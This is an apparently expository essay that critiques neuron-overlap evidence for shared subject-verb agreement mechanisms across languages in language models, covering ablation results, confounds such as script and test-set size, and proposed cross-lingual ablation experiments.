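Kryvosheieva and colleagues gave models complete sentences, some of them with a grammatical error, much as de Varda and Marelli had done with encoders. For each neuron in the residual stream, they recorded the activation at the last token of the sentence, dropped its sign, and calculated

t = (average size on correct sentences − average size on incorrect sentences) / standard error of the difference

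They kept the 1% of neurons with the highest t. Because the method ignores the sign of a neuron's value, it can miss useful neurons. For example, a neuron with a value of 2 on every correct sentence and −2 on every incorrect one separates them perfectly, but its average size is 2 on both, so its t is zero.

The researchers began with seven models and the 67 English phenomena in BLiMP. For each phenomenon, they used half of the sentence pairs to find the top 1% of neurons, set those neurons to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they set a random 1% to zero.

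The loss varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma, 12.7 in Mistral, and between 3.9 and 5.5 in four other models. In DeepSeek it was 0.8, less than the average loss across the models from removing random neurons. Removing more neurons also weakened the contrast between selected and random neurons. With 5% removed, the loss was 15.2 points for the selected neurons and 12.7 for random ones.

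A second kind of ablation also gave a smaller contrast. Setting the selected neurons to an average value caused a drop of 7.9 points, compared with 5.8 for random neurons. The researchers used a single average over all neurons in all layers, whereas mean ablation usually uses each neuron's own average. A neuron that normally stays near 50 would therefore get the same replacement value as one that stays near 0, which could do damage unrelated to grammar.

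These figures cover all 67 phenomena, from agreement to word order in questions. The neurons for agreement form a recognizable group. The lists for different tests of English subject–verb agreement shared 40% of their neurons on average. They shared 23% with lists for other kinds of agreement, such as "this dog" and "these dogs", and only 7% with lists for other grammatical phenomena.

### English, Russian and Chinese

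Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared languages using Gemma-3-4B, the model in which removing neurons had the largest effect. Its 34 layers have 2,560 neurons each, so 1% is about 870 neurons, and two random lists of that size would share about nine.

The English and Russian lists of agreement neurons shared 10.0% of their entries, or about 87 neurons. The English and Chinese lists shared 2.2%, or about 19. The researchers ran ablations only in English. They did not remove the neurons found in Russian and test the model in English, or the reverse, so this part of the study compares only the neurons' locations.

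The table gives the average overlap for several kinds of agreement, as a percentage of the list:

| Neurons for | Same kind of agreement, same language | Non-agreement grammar, same language | Agreement in English | Non-agreement grammar in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian verbs and subjects | 21.4 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Russian adjectives and nouns | 39.3 | 19.2 | 11.1 | 6.0 |
| Chinese classifiers and nouns | 10.9 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
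| Chinese pronouns, number | 31.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Chinese pronouns, gender | 8.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The Russian agreement lists overlap about twice as much with English agreement as with the rest of English grammar. This is good evidence that the two languages share some neurons for agreement in particular. But the list for Russian subjects and verbs overlaps even more with non-agreement grammar in Russian.

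Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so the Chinese result is not evidence about subject–verb agreement. The Chinese tests cover pronouns, which must match the noun they refer to, and classifiers, which link a number to a noun and depend on the noun's meaning. Only the classifiers overlap with English agreement more than expected by chance. The difference between 10.0% and 2.2% could therefore arise because Russian and English have similar kinds of agreement and Chinese has different ones, regardless of how similar their syntax is otherwise.

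Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that many agreement neurons are specific to one language, because the overlap is far lower between languages than within a language. This comparison isn't quite fair, since the within-language figures come from a single set of test sentences, while the English and Russian sentences come from different sets. A program generated the English sentences from templates, and the Russian ones come from natural text.

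In English, changing the test set alone lowers the overlap about as much. The researchers also looked for subject–verb neurons using three other English test sets. Averaged over all seven models, the BLiMP lists shared 18.3%, 9.8% and 6.1% of their neurons with the lists from these sets. The 6.1% is for natural sentences from Wikipedia. Noise can't be the main cause of that low figure, because lists from two halves of the Wikipedia set shared 58.5% of their neurons. So the lists from two sets of English sentences about the same rule can share fewer neurons than the English and Russian lists. The 10.0% may reflect differences between the test sentences as much as differences between the languages.

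As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in correct English sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but still grammatical. The neurons that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement lists by 13.3%, averaged over the seven models. Some of the "agreement" neurons may therefore respond to anything unexpected, and such neurons could easily appear on the lists of many languages without being part of an agreement mechanism.

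### Ninety languages and one procedure

MultiBLiMP avoids the problem of different test sets, because Jumelet and colleagues built the sentences in the same way for every language. They searched grammatically labelled sentences for subjects and their verbs, then looked up a form of each verb that didn't agree with its subject and swapped it in, turning "The boys walk" into "The boys walks". To balance the data, they kept at most 100 pairs for each condition and favoured rarer combinations of subject, verb, distance and attractors. The final 128,321 pairs cover agreement in number, person and gender.

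Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the pairs for subject–verb number agreement, again with Gemma-3-4B. The overlap ranged from 71.8% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech (about 625 of 870 neurons) to zero for some language pairs, such as Tamil and Breton.

They then asked whether languages with similar syntax share more neurons. The researchers measured syntactic similarity as the cosine similarity between two languages' lists of syntactic features in the lang2vec database. Complete data were available for 57 languages, which gave 1,586 pairs after they excluded ten pairs with faulty values. The Spearman correlation between syntactic similarity and neuron overlap was 0.46, so languages with more similar syntax tend to share more neurons, with many exceptions.

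The reported p-value of 8 × 10⁻⁸⁴ was calculated as if the 1,586 pairs were independent. But each language appears in about 56 pairs, so one language with an unusual list affects all of them. A fairer test would shuffle the names of the 57 languages many times and count how often the correlation is as high as the real one. A correlation of 0.46 would probably still be significant, but with a far less extreme p-value.

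### Is similar syntax the reason?

Part of the trend could come from the researchers' choice to always measure activations at the last token of the sentence. Tamil usually puts the verb, where the error would appear, at the end of the sentence, while Breton usually puts it near the beginning, so the model reads many more words between the error and the last token in Breton. The neurons that respond to an error immediately may differ from those that still respond ten words later. Word order is among the syntactic features in lang2vec, so languages with similar syntax would tend to have their errors at similar distances from the end. Measuring activations at the verb would remove this problem.

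A shared script could explain some of the overlap, because languages with similar syntax often use the same alphabet and therefore share tokens. It can't explain all of it, since the English and Russian agreement lists overlap well above chance. Hindi and Urdu, which are both in MultiBLiMP, would be a good test because their everyday grammar is nearly identical but their scripts are different. Serbo-Croatian would be even better because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A researcher could convert the same sentences from one script to the other and measure how much of the 71.8% overlap with Czech remains.

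**Word endings.** Serbo-Croatian and Czech also have similar verb forms. "He drinks" is *pije* in both, and "they drink" is *piju* in Serbo-Croatian and *pijí* in Czech. If the tokenizer splits such verbs in the same places, the model receives nearly the same tokens in both languages, and the same neurons may respond for that reason. Stańczak and colleagues proposed that models align grammatical markers across languages even without shared vocabulary, but a high overlap between two Slavic languages is weak evidence for this. A test using only verbs whose endings share no tokens would be more informative.

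Related languages tend to have similar syntax, vocabulary and endings together, and most of the languages in MultiBLiMP are Indo-European. In the encoders that Stańczak and colleagues studied, overlap also tended to rise with syntactic similarity, but they note that this depended heavily on which categories were typical of one branch of a family. The correlation was highest for animacy, which in their sample was almost exclusive to Slavic languages. Repeating the MultiBLiMP analysis using only pairs of languages from different families would show whether similar syntax matters on its own.

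Gidi and colleagues' results suggest that languages do not have to belong to the same family to share heads. Their marking languages include Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Turkish, none of which is Indo-European, and they report that the high correlations are not limited to a few closely related languages. Being related does not seem to be enough either. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are close relatives of German and Icelandic and use the same alphabet, but as a group they have much less in common with the marking languages. For heads, visible agreement predicts sharing better than family does, although this is partly because languages without agreement have nothing to share.

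Stańczak and colleagues found that, in encoders, languages with more training text tend to share more neurons. Jumelet and colleagues found that models judge agreement more accurately in languages that are common on the web. Many of these are European languages with similar syntax, so the amount of training text could explain why syntactically similar languages share more neurons.

However, a lack of training text doesn't easily explain the extreme case of Tamil and Breton. Gemma-3-27B, a larger version of the model that Kryvosheieva and colleagues used, chose the correct sentence in about 98% of the Tamil pairs and 97% of the Breton ones. Unless the smaller version is much worse, it also handles agreement well in both languages, yet they share none of its top-ranked neurons.

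The amount of test data could also matter. Counting all kinds of agreement, MultiBLiMP has 4,256 pairs for Czech and 3,286 for Serbo-Croatian, but 382 for Tamil, 260 for Breton and only 12 for Warlpiri, an Australian language. Small samples give unreliable lists. In one English test set with only 40 pairs, the lists from the two halves shared 2.4% of their neurons.

Here is an invented example of how this could produce a trend. Suppose every pair of languages really shares 40% of its agreement neurons, whatever their syntax. For languages with plenty of test sentences, two lists from the same language share 80%. For languages with few sentences, they share 30%. The expected overlap between two languages is roughly 40% of the geometric mean of these figures:

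| Pair of languages | Expected overlap |
|---|---|
| Both with many sentences | 0.4 × 80% = 32% |
| One with many, one with few | 0.4 × 49% = 20% |
| Both with few sentences | 0.4 × 30% = 12% |

If the languages with many sentences are mostly European and have similar syntax, overlap will rise with syntactic similarity even though syntax has no effect in this example. Kryvosheieva and colleagues could check for this by using the same number of pairs for every language and dividing each overlap by the overlap between two samples of the same language. They could then fit a regression that also includes script, language family and training data to see how much of the trend syntax could still explain.

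## Does overlap show that a model depends on the shared units?

Even if a better-controlled comparison confirmed that Czech and Serbo-Croatian share most of their top-ranked neurons in Gemma-3-4B, it wouldn't show that the model uses one mechanism for both languages. Agreement in each language would also have to depend on those neurons, and the model would have to use them specifically for agreement and in the same way in both languages. Inferring separate mechanisms from low overlap is also risky, because a model can use the same mechanism for two languages whose top-ranked neurons mostly differ.

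### Units that the model can do without

A high rank doesn't always mean that a model depends on a unit. De Varda and Marelli's neuron 5066 responded to agreement errors in several languages, yet their classifiers did equally well without it.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* tested groups of units by setting them to zero in small GPT-2 models, each trained on English and one of 15 other languages. The researchers selected units much as Kryvosheieva and colleagues had, taking the 5% that responded most strongly to grammatical English sentences compared with ungrammatical ones. When the units came from inside the attention blocks and MLPs, removing them lowered accuracy on BLiMP by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. But when the researchers selected coordinates of the layers' outputs, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues had done, removing them did about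 as much harm as removing random coordinates, so the models did not especially depend on these coordinates even though they responded to grammar.

The result also depended on the prompt. When the researchers put a translation before the sentence, removing the selected layer outputs lowered accuracy by nearly 5%. They suggest that the translation shifts the important units to the last layers, so few later layers remain to compensate for the removal.

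Overlap can still be a useful clue. The researchers found that removing units that ranked highly both with and without the translation did more than twice as much harm as removing the same number of units that ranked highly only with it. A unit on both lists is less likely to be there by chance, so we might also expect removing units that rank highly in two languages to do more harm. However, these removal tests all measured accuracy in English, as did those of Kryvosheieva and colleagues.

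### Units that do something broader

Two languages' lists can also overlap because some units matter for almost any task. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, measured how large this effect can be. They gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, prompts like "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". They counted how often each attention head made a large contribution. The counts for English and Chinese prompts had a Pearson correlation of 0.72.

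Zhang and colleagues then compared the English prompts with an unrelated English task, putting verbs in the past tense, and the correlation was still 0.48. Many of the heads shared by the two English tasks also appeared for the Chinese prompts, and the researchers suspect that these heads are important for a wide range of tasks. The correlation of 0.72 between languages is therefore good evidence of sharing mainly because it is higher than 0.48.

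Gidi and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.59 for agreement among languages that mark it. A suitable baseline for their study would be the correlation between the French map for agreement and the French map for another task, such as choosing a tense. The 0.48 figure isn't the right baseline because they measured heads differently. Their minimal-pair score already excludes heads that make every verb ending more likely, but it can't exclude a head that reads the pronoun for many purposes.

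### Different circuits for the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different parts must work differently. They extracted 75 circuits for English agreement from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a subject and an attractor of the opposite number, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". They used four sets of prompts, grouped by how common their nouns were in the models' training text, and a fifth set that mixed the groups. For each model, they extracted three circuits per set, each from a separate sample of prompts.

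The method starts with all the connections between heads and MLPs. It replaces the signal in one connection at a time with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. The remaining circuits kept about 90% to 94% of each model's accuracy on average.

The main comparison uses three bands in which the nouns have the same distribution of lengths. Overlap here is intersection over union:

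| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.98 |

Circuits from different noun-frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band, and slightly more in Pythia-410m. Most of the difference between two circuits therefore seems to come from noise in the extraction, not from how common the nouns are.

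Transfer efficiency measures whether the connections that differ are specialised. Makou and colleagues began with the connections common to all three bands and added those found in only one band, such as the one with the rarest nouns. They then calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other bands / gain on the band itself

If the added connections raised accuracy by 30 percentage points for rare nouns and 29 for other nouns, the result would be 0.97 (29/30). Specialised connections would give a value near zero. The measured values were all at least 0.94, so connections that looked specific to one band helped almost equally with the others. Whole circuits were only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band, and the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-410m.

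To check that their method could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy its answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used mainly attention for one rule and mainly MLPs for the other. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 predicted from their sizes alone. The transfer efficiency was about −0.06, meaning that connections found for one rule gave no benefit on the other.

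Low overlap between languages is therefore not enough to show that a model uses separate mechanisms. English and Russian share only 10% of their top agreement neurons in Gemma-3-4B, but a circuit found with English sentences might still work on Russian ones, and this would have to be tested.

However, these results don't show that one mechanism can produce an overlap as low as 10%. All the agreement prompts were in English and used the same two verbs, and the average overlap never fell below 0.54.

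The study also gives a reason not to rely on overlap among many languages. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions' circuits recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, while those that appeared in all five recovered much less. Requiring a unit to be on every list can thus discard much of a mechanism that all the conditions use. For the same reason, the small number of neurons that de Varda and Marelli found on all five languages' lists may understate sharing.

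A model could also contain two copies of the same mechanism, one for each language. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-2 with a Chinese model that has the same architecture but was trained separately, so the two share no units. Both models completed the "Susan and Mary" prompts in much the same way. In each, some heads detected the repeated name, others steered attention away from it, and others copied the remaining name. If a multilingual model had one such set of heads for English and another for Chinese, correcting the English heads would leave the Chinese ones unchanged.

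### Overlap depends on the choice of axes

Suppose a model's preference for the plural verb equals the sum of the activations of two neurons. Replacing a singular subject with a plural one changes the activations by these invented amounts:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | +1.1 | +0.9 | 2.0 |
| English | +0.9 | +1.1 | 2.0 |

If we list only the most important neuron, the French list contains neuron 1 and the English list contains neuron 2, so the overlap is zero. But we can describe the same activations, x₁ and x₂, with two other numbers:

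u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

A plural subject now changes u by 1.41 in both languages, and v by 0.14 in French and −0.14 in English. The sum of the two neurons equals √2 × u, so u produces the whole effect of 2.0. Both lists now contain u, and the overlap is 100%, even though we changed only the axes we use to describe the model.

The same problem gets worse when more neurons carry number. Suppose 400 of the 1,024 neurons in a layer carry it equally strongly, and in the same way in French and English. Small measurement errors then determine which 30 of the 400 make each language's list. On average, the two lists will share 900/400 = 2.25 of their 30 neurons, or less than a tenth, even though the languages share the number signal completely. Lists drawn at random from all 1,024 neurons would share 0.88 on average.

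High overlap can be equally misleading. Suppose a plural subject changes the two neurons by (0.8, 0.6) in French and (0.8, −0.6) in English, and that in each language the model adds up the activations using the same numbers as weights. Patching neuron 1 has an effect of 0.64 in both languages, and patching neuron 2 has an effect of 0.36. The rankings match perfectly. But in an English sentence, the French signal has an effect of only

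0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.28

while the English signal has an effect of 1.

This matters most for coordinates of the residual stream, which Mueller and colleagues, de Varda and Marelli, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues all compared. In most recent autoregressive transformers, rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the predictions exactly the same, but it could change the overlap between two languages' lists. MLP neurons don't have this problem because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and attention heads don't have it because each has its own attention pattern.

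Experiments that move a signal along a direction avoid the problem, as when the English number direction switched Spanish verbs between singular and plural in Gemma 2B. Sparse features, like those of Brinkmann and colleagues, also offer better axes if the autoencoder finds the right ones. But languages can share a direction without sharing the whole mechanism. Boguraev and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has a dual (a form for exactly two) as well as a singular and a plural. An English number direction might work in Arabic without showing how the model handles the dual.

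### Removing English units and testing Russian

To find out whether Russian agreement depends on the units that matter in English, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Rank the model's units using English sentences, then rank them again using Russian ones.
2. Replace the top English units with their average values on Russian sentences, and measure how often the model still chooses the right verb in new Russian sentences.
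3. Repeat this with the top Russian units, and with random units from the same layers.
4. Test the same changes on Russian predictions unrelated to agreement, such as choosing the present or past tense after "now" or "yesterday".

The averages should come from Russian because a neuron may have a different typical value in each language. Using the English average could push the model towards English and harm all its Russian predictions.

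Here are invented results for three possible outcomes, as the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Outcome | Russian agreement, English units removed | Russian agreement, Russian units removed | Russian agreement, random units removed | Russian tense, English units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | 27 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Separate mechanisms | 3 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| General damage | 27 | 30 | 2 | 28 |

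A simple score compares the English units with the Russian ones after subtracting the effect of random units:

relative dependence = (English units − random units) / (Russian units − random units)

The score is (27 − 2)/(30 − 2) = 0.89 if the mechanism is shared and (3 − 2)/(30 − 2) = 0.04 if the mechanisms are separate. In the shared case, disabling units chosen without any Russian sentences harms Russian agreement nearly as much as disabling units chosen for it, and barely affects tense.

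General damage to the model also gives 0.89. The last column distinguishes this case from a shared mechanism, because a model with general damage gets tense wrong as often as agreement. The English units may then help the model choose any verb, or process Russian at all.

Removing the Russian units checks whether the test works. If even this does little harm, other units are probably compensating, and we could conclude nothing from a small effect of removing the English units.

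The researcher could also split the English list into units that are on the Russian list and units that are not. If removing the units on both lists doesn't harm Russian agreement, the overlap overstates how much the languages share. If removing the units found only on the English list does harm Russian agreement, the overlap understates how much they share.

### The closest experiments so far

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for number agreement, but researchers have removed units or information across languages for other purposes. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) describes how to find the directions that encode gender in one language (English, French or Spanish) and remove them from another of the three. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), researchers removed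 parameters and measured how well the models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories. Removing a small core shared by English, Chinese and French made the predictions much worse in all three languages, whereas removing parameters specific to one language mainly affected that language. The damage from removing the core was too broad to show whether the languages share any particular grammatical mechanism.

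Zhang and colleagues came closer with their past-tense task. They gave Qwen2-0.5B-instruct prompts of the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", in English and Chinese. English requires a new verb form ("walked"), while Chinese repeats the same one. They removed three groups of components and measured the effect in both languages:

| Components removed | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
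| Three heads in layer 21 that promote the verb to be repeated | Past-tense form falls 142 places in the model's ranking of next words | Verb falls 202 places |
| Two heads in layer 19 that promote past-tense verbs | Present-tense form rises 83 places, past-tense form hardly moves | Verb rises 5 places |
| The MLPs in the last few layers | Right verb ranks first in 18% of prompts, down from 58% | Right verb ranks first in 24% of prompts, down from 25% |

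Without the last MLPs, Qwen also preferred the past-tense form to the present-tense one in only 47% of English prompts, down from 97%.

The model depends on the heads in layer 21 in both languages, but these heads select which verb to repeat, not its tense. They also promote synonyms and words with similar spellings. A researcher studying tense who looked only at overlap could easily mistake them for shared tense heads.

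The two heads in layer 19 represent the past tense even when the input is Chinese, and they promote Chinese verbs with *le*, a suffix for completed actions. But removing them did not make the Chinese answers worse, so the model encodes tense in these heads without depending on them for these answers.

The MLP result suggests that the last step can be specific to one language, but we can't infer from it whether the same is true for English and Russian. The Chinese prompts required no change of form, so the components that produce English word endings weren't needed there. Russian verbs do change with their subjects, so a model might use some of the same MLPs for both languages.

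The closest experiment on number agreement is by Boguraev and colleagues, who learned a direction in one language and swapped the signal along it in another. The swap worked better between languages with more similar syntax at all three positions they tested. This gives causal support to the trend that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found in overlap, at least among Indo-European languages. In mGPT, the amount of training text in a language was only weakly related to how well its directions worked in other languages, although the comparison covered at most 13 languages.

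Rahbar got a less clear result with a more varied set of languages. Classifiers trained to detect agreement errors in one language were less accurate in languages with different syntax (a correlation of −0.66 with syntactic distance). But when Rahbar added the classifiers' directions to the model, their advantage over random directions showed no reliable trend with distance. There was an apparent trend across the 272 language pairs (p = 0.0006), but it was not significant after accounting for the pairs coming from only 17 languages (p = 0.155). The classifiers failed in four languages, so the study may have missed a real trend. Still, it shows that the same language pairs can rank differently on a measure of similarity than on a measure of causal effect.

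The swaps by Boguraev and colleagues show that a direction can control the verb, but not that the model depends on it. The missing test of dependence could use the same directions. It would hold the signal along the English direction at its average over Russian sentences and count how many Russian verbs the model gets wrong.
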